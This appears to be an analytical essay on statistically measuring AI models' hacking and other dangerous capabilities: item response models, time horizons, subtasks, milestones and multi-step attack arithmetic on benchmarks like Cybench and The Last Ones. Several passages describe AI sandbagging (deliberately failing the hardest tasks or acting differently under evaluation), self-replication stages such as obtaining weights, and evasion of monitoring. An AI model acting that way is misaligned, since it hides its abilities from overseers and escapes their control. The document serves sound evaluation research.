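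Since the order is only approximate, failing one top task is weak evidence that a model would fail other tasks of the same length, or even longer ones. Ordering the tasks separately for each skill could help, because a model that is excellent at web attacks may be mediocre at cryptography. But Irregular warns that ability can be uneven even within one narrow skill, and splitting the tasks by skill leaves fewer at each level of difficulty. Dividing AISI's eight expert tasks evenly among vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography would leave two for each.

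### Checking a ladder

The number of tasks at the hardest level is the easiest thing to check. To conclude with 95% confidence that a model can solve fewer than one in ten tasks at some level, a tester would need to try 29 and see the model fail them all, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just under 0.05. This also assumes the 29 are a random sample of tasks at that level. Irregular's Elite group has only seven tasks, and AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

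The tasks also need to be spaced closely enough in difficulty to show where a model's ability runs out. Irregular once found that recent models had solved most of its existing tasks, even those it rated hard, while no model had solved any of its new attack scenarios. Two models could have differed greatly in ability and still produced that result. Zhang and colleagues avoided such a gap in Cybench by choosing tasks whose first-solve times rose fairly steadily, on a logarithmic scale, from minutes to a day.

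A person or system should already have solved the hardest task, because every model would fail an impossible one, including models with dangerous skills. Each Cybench task comes with a script that solves it, and the designers run these scripts automatically to confirm that the tasks still work. A later success can also show that a task is solvable. Claude Mythos Preview had failed the Cooling Tower range, but a newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Solvability is harder to prove for challenges without planted flaws, like those in FrontierCyber, because the tester may not know in advance whether a usable flaw exists.

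The last check is whether a task is hard because of the skill it is supposed to test. Peters found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were unsolvable. Krsteski and Meyer point out that a difficulty estimate based on models' results also reflects faults like this and overly strict marking. They suggest comparing each task's actual difficulty with the difficulty predicted from its description, and investigating tasks that are unexpectedly hard. Their predictions are too weak to prove that a task is broken, but testers can use them to choose which tasks to inspect.

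Even when a task works properly, failure on it can be misleading if the task requires several abilities at once. When a model gets stuck partway through one of AISI's cyber ranges, AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Giving the model the same step as a separate task, with the tools it needs, would help distinguish the two. If it then succeeds, the failure on the range is weak evidence about its hacking skill, and a better scaffold might be enough to get it through.

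## Fit an item response model and see what the top tasks add

Once the tasks are in order, a tester can calculate how much failure on the hardest ones adds to what the easier ones already showed. The standard tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place test-taker ability and question difficulty on one scale. Exam designers use it to compare students who answered different questions, for example on the SAT, the American college admissions test. In AI testing, the test-takers are AI models and the questions are tasks.

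### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, starts from the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It assumes that the odds depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and that each extra unit of ability multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. If p is the chance of success, then:

p ÷ (1 − p) = exp(ability − difficulty)

Solving for p gives the usual form:

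p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability is the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of solving a task. Its chance is 88% on a task two units below its ability, 12% on a task two units above it and 1.8% on a task four units above it. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the gaps between them unchanged.

Suppose a ladder has four rungs of ten tasks each, and the testers know from earlier models' results that the rungs have difficulties of −2, 0, 2 and 4. A new model attempts each task once. It solves nine tasks at difficulty −2, five at 0, one at 2 and none at 4, which is a ceiling failure.

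The testers estimate the AI model's ability by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes these results most likely. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, 15. An AI model with an ability of 0 would solve 15.2 of these tasks on average, so the estimate is slightly lower, at −0.04.

### What each rung adds

This estimate is more precise when the results were harder to predict. Each task contributes information equal to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success on that task. This is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is even, and approaches zero when success or failure is almost certain. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the tasks.

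| Difficulty | Solved | Chance per task at ability 0 | Information from the rung | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 of 10 | 88% | 1.05 | 22% |
| 0 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 2.50 | 52% |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 12% | 1.05 | 22% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 1.8% | 0.18 | 3.7% |

The total information is 4.78, so the standard error is 0.46. The top rung has a quarter of the tasks but provides under 4% of the information. A model with an ability of 0 would fail all ten top tasks 83% of the time, so the model's failure on all of them was to be expected. Without the top rung, the testers would have estimated an ability of 0.00 instead of −0.04, with a standard error of 0.47 instead of 0.46.

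If the model's true ability were 2, it would still fail all ten top tasks 28% of the time, so these failures favour an ability of 0 over 2 by only about three to one. The results on the lower three rungs favour 0 over 2 by about 7,400 to one, so almost all the evidence about this model's limits comes from the tasks below the top.

The top tasks would be much more useful for testing a stronger model. They would supply two-thirds of the information about a model with an ability of 4, because it would have a 50% chance of passing each of them and the lower-level tasks would be easy for it.

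The Rasch estimate also depends only on how many tasks a model solved, not on which ones. If the invented model had solved one more task, its estimated ability would have risen to 0.17, an increase of less than half a standard error, whether that task was a top task or the tenth task on the easiest rung. A tester should report success on a top task separately, because it matters far more to someone deciding whether the model is dangerous.

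### How sharply a task separates models

The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a second number, its discrimination:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a discrimination of 1, this is the Rasch model again. With a discrimination of 2, the chance of success rises from 12% to 88% as ability increases from one unit below the task's difficulty to one unit above. With a discrimination near zero, ability hardly affects the result, which might happen if the marking is faulty.

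The information from a task becomes discrimination² × p(1 − p). A task with higher discrimination is therefore more informative about models near its difficulty but less informative about models far from it. If the top tasks in the example had a discrimination of 2, the model would have a 0.03% chance of solving each, and the information from that rung would fall from 0.18 to 0.01.

Testers rarely know the difficulties in advance, so they estimate the tasks' properties and the models' abilities from the same table of which models solved which tasks. One common method, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the models' abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over that curve to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination. It then holds those values fixed and estimates each model's ability.

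Fitting an item response model works best with many test-takers. Studies of human exams often have thousands, but studies of AI have far fewer. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 questions. The benchmarks cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. In this study, "ability" means a tendency to give the response that a benchmark rewards, not a dangerous skill, but the statistical problems are the same.

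Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so the Rasch assumption was wrong for these questions. But the estimates were unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions on one benchmark, HarmBench. In the second half, those questions kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding priors, which are starting assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised this to 76%. A hacking test with a dozen models would need priors even more, and its results would depend more on them.

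The information function also lets testers shorten a test. In adaptive testing, a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and then chooses the most informative question for that level. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97 to 99% less than running the whole benchmark. An adaptive test of the model in the four-rung example would leave the top tasks until last. This is efficient for measuring ability, but a tester looking for a rare dangerous success would still need to run the top tasks.

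### Tasks that nobody has solved

In the example, the testers knew that the top tasks had a difficulty of 4. If no model had ever solved them, the testers could not have estimated that number from the results. For a model with an ability of 0, ten failures are 62% likely if the difficulty is 3, 83% likely if it is 4 and almost certain if it is 10. Raising the difficulty always makes the failures more likely, so the maximum likelihood estimate goes to infinity.

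Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which every model got the same result. Similarly, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson dropped 85 of 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, because none of their 29 models had answered them correctly. The remaining questions gave much less information at the ability levels of the strongest models, so the test measured those models imprecisely despite being known for its difficulty.

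If every model fails all the top tasks, a tester can drop those tasks or let their estimated difficulty go to infinity. Either way, the failures don't affect the estimated abilities. To give the tasks a finite difficulty, the tester needs a prior or other evidence, such as how long the tasks take people. The apparent gap between a model's ability and that difficulty then depends on the prior or the other evidence.

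An item response model fitted to real security tasks shows how to interpret results on the hardest ones. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on defensive work. In each of the 250 tasks, the model has to find and repair flaws planted in a real open-source program, without being told their type, location or number. Automated tests then check whether the known attacks no longer work and the software still does its job. Each model had four attempts per task, with an hour for each.

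Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding on 67% of attempts and solving 79% of tasks at least once. The Rasch fit put 66 of the 250 tasks above Opus 5.5's ability. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted the Rasch model to 300 random resamples of the data, the number was between 48 and 78 in 95% of them, so the boundary is approximate.

A task difficulty above a model's ability means only that the model's predicted chance of success is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Of the 250 tasks, 20 were never solved by any model. Because every model made the same number of attempts at each task, those 20 must have the highest estimated difficulty, so they are among the 66 tasks with estimated difficulty above the best model's ability. Each of the other 46 was solved by at least one model, so reporting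 that all 66 were beyond the best model would overstate the result.

Models that solve nothing or everything cause the same problem as unsolved tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a reanalysis that had to leave out three early language models because they had never solved any of the fully private tasks, so the data set no lower limit on their ability estimates. If a model solves every task, its estimate has no upper limit, which is one reason to keep a tight token budget in some tests. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but accepts this to get results it can measure and compare.

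### Several skills on one scale

A single ability score makes sense only if the same models tend to do well on all the tasks. In the study of 192 models, one underlying trait explained 47% of the variation in results between models, and three traits explained 77%. The three were strictness about refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling requests that are harmful only in context. Models that do well on some of the benchmarks tend to do badly on others, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Skills probably conflict less often than these behaviours, so hacking tasks may fit one scale better.

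Sharma and colleagues concluded that Humanity's Last Exam measures a single general ability. Their stronger evidence is that subject labels such as "chemistry" explained just 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, though with only 29 models, smaller differences between subjects would be hard to detect. They also found that a single ability accounted for 99.8% of the variation that questions share. This is weaker evidence because they calculated the figure from a fit that assumed one ability, and with 428 questions the formula gives a value close to 1 even if each question is only weakly related to that ability.

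The security results look less uniform. On CWE-bench, the top four models scored within three percentage points of one another overall, but each led on at least one of ten classes of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Each model had only four attempts per task, so luck accounts for some of these differences.

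The claim that the top rung adds almost nothing in the four-rung example depends on all four rungs testing the same skill. Suppose instead that the lower three rungs test attacks on websites, while the top rung tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The model's success on the lower rungs would then be weak evidence about its reverse engineering, and the ten failures would be the main evidence about that skill. The failures would still be weak evidence about its attacks on websites. A tester can check whether the rungs test the same skill by fitting each skill separately, if there are enough tasks, or by adding some easier reverse-engineering tasks.

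### Failures with a common cause

The example also treats the ten failures as independent evidence. Statisticians call this assumption local independence, meaning that once ability and difficulty are fixed, the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on another. A missing tool, a broken server or a safety filter can violate this assumption by causing many failures at once. CWE-bench, for instance, counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider blocks the request.

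Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured this problem in METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. A standard fit that assumed repeated runs of a model on the same task were independent predicted that about 60% of the sets of runs would either all succeed or all fail. The actual figure was 83%. Nguyen and Fithian therefore added a parameter for the correlation between runs and an effect for each "family" of similar tasks.

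Correlated results make an estimate look more precise than it is. If the 40 tasks in the example gave only as much information as 20 independent tasks spread evenly over the rungs, the standard error would rise from 0.46 to 0.65.

### Guessing, memory and deliberate failure

In the Rasch and two-parameter models, the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get harder. On a multiple-choice test, an AI model can guess, so some item response models add a third parameter that sets a floor on the chance of success. With four options, the floor is 25%. The AI model in the example would then have a 26% chance on each top question, and ten wrong answers in a row would be only about 5% likely. Such a result might mean the model was refusing to answer or had picked up a wrong belief. Guessing the hidden string in a CTF is practically impossible, so the floor there is close to zero.

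A floor can't correct for memorised answers, because memorisation helps some models on some tasks and not others. If a model solved several of the easier tasks from memory, its estimated ability would be too high, and so would its predicted chance of solving the top tasks. Failure on the top tasks would then look more surprising than it should.

A person-fit test can detect such problems by checking whether a model's pattern of successes and failures is plausible for its estimated ability. Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones is suspicious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the test on models after telling them that they were being evaluated and should therefore be as cautious as possible. It flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only on its weakest category of harmful request, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change. It flagged only 35% of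 runs in which the model changed its behaviour on every question, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability. The test also wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models.

A person-fit test would help little with a ceiling failure, because a model that deliberately failed only the hardest tasks would produce the same pattern as an honest model that had reached its limit. In the example, even a model with an ability of 2 could deliberately fail the few top-rung tasks it might have solved, and its results would not look unusual.

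### Predicting results on new tasks

Testers can check a fit by hiding some of the results and trying to predict them. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) did this with four coding benchmarks. They estimated each task's difficulty with the Rasch model, then trained a second statistical model to predict difficulty from the task's instructions, existing code, automatic tests and reference solution. They used the second model on held-back tasks.

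They measured the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

| What the prediction used | AUC across the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Only the average success rate of the model and its scaffold | 0.66–0.73 |
| Ability, and difficulty predicted from the task's contents | 0.76–0.84 |
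| Ability and difficulty, fitted with the hidden results included | 0.92–0.95 |

The middle row shows that the task's contents improve the predictions, and the gap between it and the row below shows how much they leave unpredicted. The predictions were worse when an entire benchmark was new to the method, with best AUCs of 0.70 and 0.74 on the two benchmarks that Ge and colleagues tried. Someone designing new top tasks could use such predictions for a rough first ordering, but would still need to run models on the tasks.

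AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a method could score well while predicting a 1.8% chance of success on tasks that models solve 5% of the time. The difference is small for a single attempt, but in a hundred independent attempts an attacker would succeed at least once 84% of the time at the lower rate and over 99% of the time at the higher one.

Ge and colleagues also modeled ability as the sum of two parts, one for the AI model and one for its scaffold. This predicted results well for new pairings of models and scaffolds that had each been seen separately, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on two benchmarks. In the example, a scaffold that added one unit of ability would raise the chance of success on each top task from 1.8% to 4.7%. The chance of failing all ten would still be 62%, so a tester who looked only at the top rung could easily miss an improvement that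 would show up much sooner on the lower rungs.

### Time horizons use the same formula

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated chance. METR's method for calculating it is an IRT model in which the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time it takes a person. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the formula is:

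p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h is the AI model's 50% time horizon. The logarithm of h is the ability, and the slope serves as the discrimination parameter. METR fits a separate slope for each AI model, whereas the usual two-parameter item response model fits one for each task.

Setting p to 50% gives t = h. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and solving for t gives:

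80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1 ÷ slope)

If tasks with a difficulty of 0 take people an hour and the slope is 1, the four rungs of the ladder correspond to tasks of about 8 minutes, 1 hour, 7.4 hours and 55 hours. An ability of −0.04 then corresponds to a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes. With a slope of 0.5 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be under 4 minutes, so quoting a horizon without its percentage can be very misleading.

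The standard error of 0.46 gives a 95% range of about 24 minutes to 2.4 hours, a factor of roughly 2.5 in each direction. Real estimates are similarly uncertain. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports error bars of about a factor of two each way, and wider ones for models near the limit of METR's tasks. It also reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a horizon applies only to the kind of task measured.

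Results on easy tasks can strongly affect estimates at the top of the scale. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Despite this improvement, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which stretched it further into the long tasks. METR also compared several ways of fitting the curve, and giving all the models the same slope predicted held-out results best.

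A few long tasks can also shift the estimate. Excluding METR's public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of its improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from the five tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the improvement may reflect a real strength that counts heavily because the sample is small. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar criticism of earlier results, in which one or two more successes among 14 tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

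Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted hidden results better than the straight line did. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than any in METR's set, so a tester who places a top rung by human time alone might put it much too high or too low.

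Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length matter most for the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty that takes people 21 minutes. For a task chosen at random from those of the same length, the 80% horizon was only 0.8 minutes, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The two analyses likely differed because Moss had treated rough estimates of human time as being as reliable as real timings. The two definitions of the horizon agree at 50%, so the 50% horizon is safer to compare between studies.

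### Peters's hacking horizons

Peters applied METR's method to hacking in 2025, using 552 tasks that take people from half a second to 25 hours. Nine models released between 2019 and mid-2025 attempted each task once, and the scaffold stopped them after 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTFs. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

About two-thirds of the tasks were short exercises in writing terminal commands, none of which took longer than four minutes. They helped determine the lower part of the curve, but many had little to do with security. Few tasks took longer than about ten minutes. The small model o4-mini ranked slightly above the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters thought this was most likely chance, since a few lucky successes on long tasks could change the order. Many of the tasks had been public for years, so some models had probably been trained on the solutions.

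All the longer tasks were CTFs, as Peters (2025) later pointed out in *Extending cyber task horizons*, so the upper end of the scale may not apply to real intrusions. In a 2026 study that, according to The Decoder, involved ten security professionals, Lyptus Research put the 50% horizon at about three hours. That is 30 times Peters's figure, but the two studies used different tasks, human timings and limits on the models, so the ratio doesn't measure progress alone.

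## Score partial progress with subtasks and milestones

Models often fail every task in a very hard test, and scores of zero don't show how close each model came. One may have gone wrong at its first command, while another may have stopped one step from the end. Testers can recover some of this information with partial credit, a score for progress on an unfinished task.

Evaluators can split the task into subtasks and ask the model about each one separately, or let it attempt the whole task and count the milestones it reaches. Subtask scores show which parts of an attack a model can do when someone else has worked out the steps, so a model can score high on them without being able to finish an attack. Counting milestones shows how far the model gets when it has to work out the steps itself.

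### Subtasks in Cybench

Zhang and colleagues wrote subtasks for the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench. In one task, the model has to get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. The five subtasks are to identify the file that contains the login details, the file that contains the flaw, the operator that causes the flaw, the type of value that defeats the check, and the flag. The model gets five turns and one answer for each subtask, and it keeps its memory from one subtask to the next.

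Zhang and colleagues report three scores. The unguided score is the share of tasks that the model solves without seeing any subtasks. The subtask-guided score is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through the earlier questions, whether or not it got them right. The subtask score is the share of each task's questions that it answers correctly, averaged over the tasks.

GPT-4o's result on the login task shows how these scores can differ. It answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, so it earned 80% on subtasks and full marks for the guided attempt. It failed to identify the file with the flaw, but the next question named that file. Without the guiding questions, the same mistake might have ended the attack.

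| Model (2024) | Tasks solved without guidance | Flags found with guidance | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 20.5% |

Of the eight models tested, OpenAI o1-preview had the highest subtask score, but it solved only four whole tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven. Each model had one attempt per task, so chance could explain a difference of three tasks. Even so, a tester who saw only the subtask scores might have named the wrong model as the most dangerous.

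Guidance doubled Llama's successes. It also let GPT-4o solve a task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes, while no task that models solved without guidance had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found one fewer flag with guidance, perhaps by chance or perhaps because it had only five turns for the final question, compared with 15 for a whole unguided task. When Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts per task and a more flexible terminal, it found 11 flags with guidance and eight without.

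Researchers still use Cybench's subtasks in late 2026, mostly because they distinguish between weak models that solve few whole tasks. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small hacking model from Alias Robotics that solved 36 of the 171 subtasks, with one attempt and five turns for each. The general-purpose model it was built from solved 13.

On the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 29% of the subtasks, although it led on CWE-bench's defensive tasks. Mistral Large 4 solved 54%, and Alias Robotics' own largest model solved 56%. Letting Opus 5.5 and Mistral Large 4 reason for longer changed their results by at most one subtask. The five-turn limit is a more likely cause of Opus 5.5's low score, since it penalises a model that explores before it answers. Any refusals would also have lowered the scores. Under conditions like these, a low subtask score is poor evidence that a leading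 model lacks the skill.

### Separate tasks for self-replication

RepliBench, AISI's self-replication test, also has separate tasks for the stages of a dangerous process. To spread, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get computing power, copy itself onto the new machine and stay there. Because the tasks are separate, a model can attempt a late stage without completing the earlier ones.

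AISI found that success rates on 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep their access to it.

Models with the same average success rate across the stages of a task can differ greatly in how often they complete the whole task. Suppose that self-replication has four stages and that success at one doesn't affect the others. A model with a 60% chance at every stage would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A model with chances of 100%, 100%, 40% and 0% has the same average but would never complete all four. If its chance at the last stage rose to 40%, its average would rise only ten points, to 70%, but it would complete all four 16% of the time.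 A model's weakest stage therefore deserves more attention than its average.

Real self-replication would also be harder than RepliBench's simplified tasks, because a model would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a model with a perfect score might not be able to replicate itself, and that the score doesn't show whether it would try.

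### Milestones inside one attempt

With milestones, the tester doesn't have to show the model a route. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave ten models ten CTF challenges, each a complete virtual computer to break into. A model worked from a second virtual computer with standard hacking tools and had up to 60 turns. The researchers took their milestones from published solutions. Typical milestones were recovering a password, getting a first foothold and gaining full control of the machine. A model earned a milestone by achieving the result, whichever tool it used.

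GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the milestones on average, and the weakest model reached 5%. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail score would have given them all zero. Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out the most expensive models, so their results don't show what the best models of early 2026 could do.

The models made most of their progress in the first 20 turns and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed, or redid work because they had not saved the results. Others got into the machine as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to gain full control. The early milestones may be easier, or the models may do worse as an attempt gets longer. Evaluators can sometimes distinguish these explanations by reading the record of the attempt, but not from the milestone score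 alone.

Evaluators also need a way to decide whether the model reached each milestone. For The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, a program checks progress automatically, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise the record of each attempt and another compare the summary with the list of milestones. To check this method, they had people mark 60 attempts, with two people marking each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 between the human markers and 0.72 between the humans and the best pair of language models. But every pair that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries did worse than chance, probably because the summaries lost or distorted evidence that the second model needed.

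The list of milestones can be wrong too. A published solution may skip steps, merge several into one or describe only one of several possible routes. A model that finds another route could then make real progress and get no credit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such cases in the attempts that people marked, but each of their challenges had a single route, and a large network is likely to have more than one.

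If the model can see the milestones, they guide it. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI models can reproduce the results of AI research papers, avoids this by hiding its marking scheme. The model has to work out for itself what the job involves, as an attacker would. The scheme is a tree in which broad requirements branch into smaller ones, and the results combine into a single score.

### Hints and supplied solutions

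Testers can also give the model part of the solution, such as the name of a technique or working code for one step, and see whether it can do the rest. A model that needs less help is closer to doing the whole task alone.

Many hacking tests already give the model some help. An exploit benchmark, for example, gives it a known flaw to exploit. AISI notes that its two ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, so success on them doesn't show that a model could get in from outside.

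AISI tested whether models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design plasmids, loops of DNA used in genetic engineering, with two levels of help. In the easy version, the testers supplied the database reference for each sequence. In the hard version, the model had to work out which sequences it needed and how to find them. By late 2025, models could retrieve sequences from general instructions alone, so finding them was no longer the main obstacle to designing a plasmid. Models still struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

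Failure despite help is stronger evidence of inability than failure without it. The hardest Cybench task depends on several insights about cryptography, and Zhang and colleagues found that no model could carry out the attack even when the subtasks pointed to the right technique. The models evidently needed more than to know which technique to use. To find out what else they lacked, a tester could give them working code for the attack and see whether they could use it to get the flag.

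If a model succeeds after a hint, that is a warning, because a person could provide the same hint. How worrying the result is depends on who could think of the hint. One that an experienced attacker might think of in a minute might never occur to a data analyst with no security training. A tester should therefore record what help the model received and which kinds of attacker could have provided it.

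### The arithmetic of a long attack

A high chance of success at each step can still mean a low chance of finishing. If an attack has n steps, the model has the same chance p of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt, then:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

Under the same assumptions, the chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ, and the average number of steps completed is the sum of pᵏ for every k from 1 to n.

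| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would fail all ten attempts 71% of the time. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would then probably report that the model could not carry out the attack. Yet if its chance per step rose to 98%, it would finish more than half the time. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning, because it rises from about 9 to about 15 while most attempts still fail.

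Real attacks rarely fit this calculation, because it assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent. One very hard step is enough to make it inaccurate. If a model has a 99.9% chance of completing each of 31 steps and a 30% chance of completing the other, its average chance per step is 97.7%. Raising that average to the 32nd power gives a 47% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 29%. Whenever the steps are independent and differ in difficulty, using the average overestimates the model's chance of finishing.

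The ability to recover from mistakes has the opposite effect. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish all 32 steps 3% of the time without retries. If it could detect each failure and retry the step once with the same chance of success, it would complete each step 99% of the time and the whole attack 72% of the time. Recovery is easy in a range with no defenders, but on a monitored network a failed attempt could raise an alarm and end the attack.

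According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them, choose between branches or fix errors caused by their own actions. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. But the failures it describes would more naturally make separate tests overestimate the risk, since a model could pass every test and still be unable to combine the tasks.

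CyScenarioBench represents each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. A model that can try two independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 50% chance of working, gets past it 75% of the time, but a formula based on a single route would put its chance at 50%.

Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose a model completes each of 32 steps in 90% of its attempts. If the same attempts fail at every step, perhaps because the model misunderstood the network at the start, the other 90% will finish the whole task. If different attempts fail at different steps, possibly none will finish. The success rates for individual steps are the same in both cases, so only uninterrupted attempts can show how often the model finishes.

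Multiplying subtask success rates can greatly underestimate how many whole tasks a model completes. Cybench tasks have an average of 4.3 subtasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's subtask score was 43.9%. If it had that chance at every subtask independently, it would have completed about 3% of the tasks, but it solved 17.5% without guidance. The main reason is probably that the tasks differ so much in difficulty. A model tends to get every part of an easy task right and few parts of a hard one, so its successes are concentrated in the easy tasks.

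Multiplying the scores of separate parts can still help to compare models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplied scores for motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often 13 models misbehaved in long simulations, but at only 0.57 for individual pairs of model and scenario. The study measured misbehaviour rather than hacking skill, but it suggests that such a product is more useful for ranking models than for predicting whether a particular attack would succeed.

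### The Last Ones

A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows the 32 steps of The Last Ones grouped into nine milestones, ending with full takeover of the network. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that finished. The figures below for unfinished attempts come from subtracting the finished ones.

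| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps, all attempts | Average steps, unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | about 18 |

Mythos Preview's ten attempts came to about 220 steps. The three finished attempts account for 96, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or an average of about 17.7 each. AISI rounded the overall average to a whole number, so the average for those seven could be anywhere from 17 to a little over 18.

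When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 had. Its overall average was six steps higher, but almost five of those steps came from the three attempts that finished. Someone who watched only the failed attempts would have seen little progress just as the model began to complete takeovers.

This comparison understates Mythos Preview's improvement. Its average excludes its best three attempts because they finished, while Opus 4.6's average still includes its best three. It would be fairer to compare the step counts from all of both models' attempts. The same problem would arise in any test like this one, because removing the finished attempts leaves only the weaker ones.

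The results also suggest that some steps are harder than others. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would complete each step 96.3% of the time, and its unfinished attempts would stop after an average of about 12 steps. Mythos Preview's stopped after about 18. A model that averaged 16 such steps would finish 22% of its attempts, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, which such a model would do about 9% of the time. Both differences fit a range in which the early steps are fairly easy and many attempts stop at harder ones later, but with so few attempts, either difference could be due to chance.

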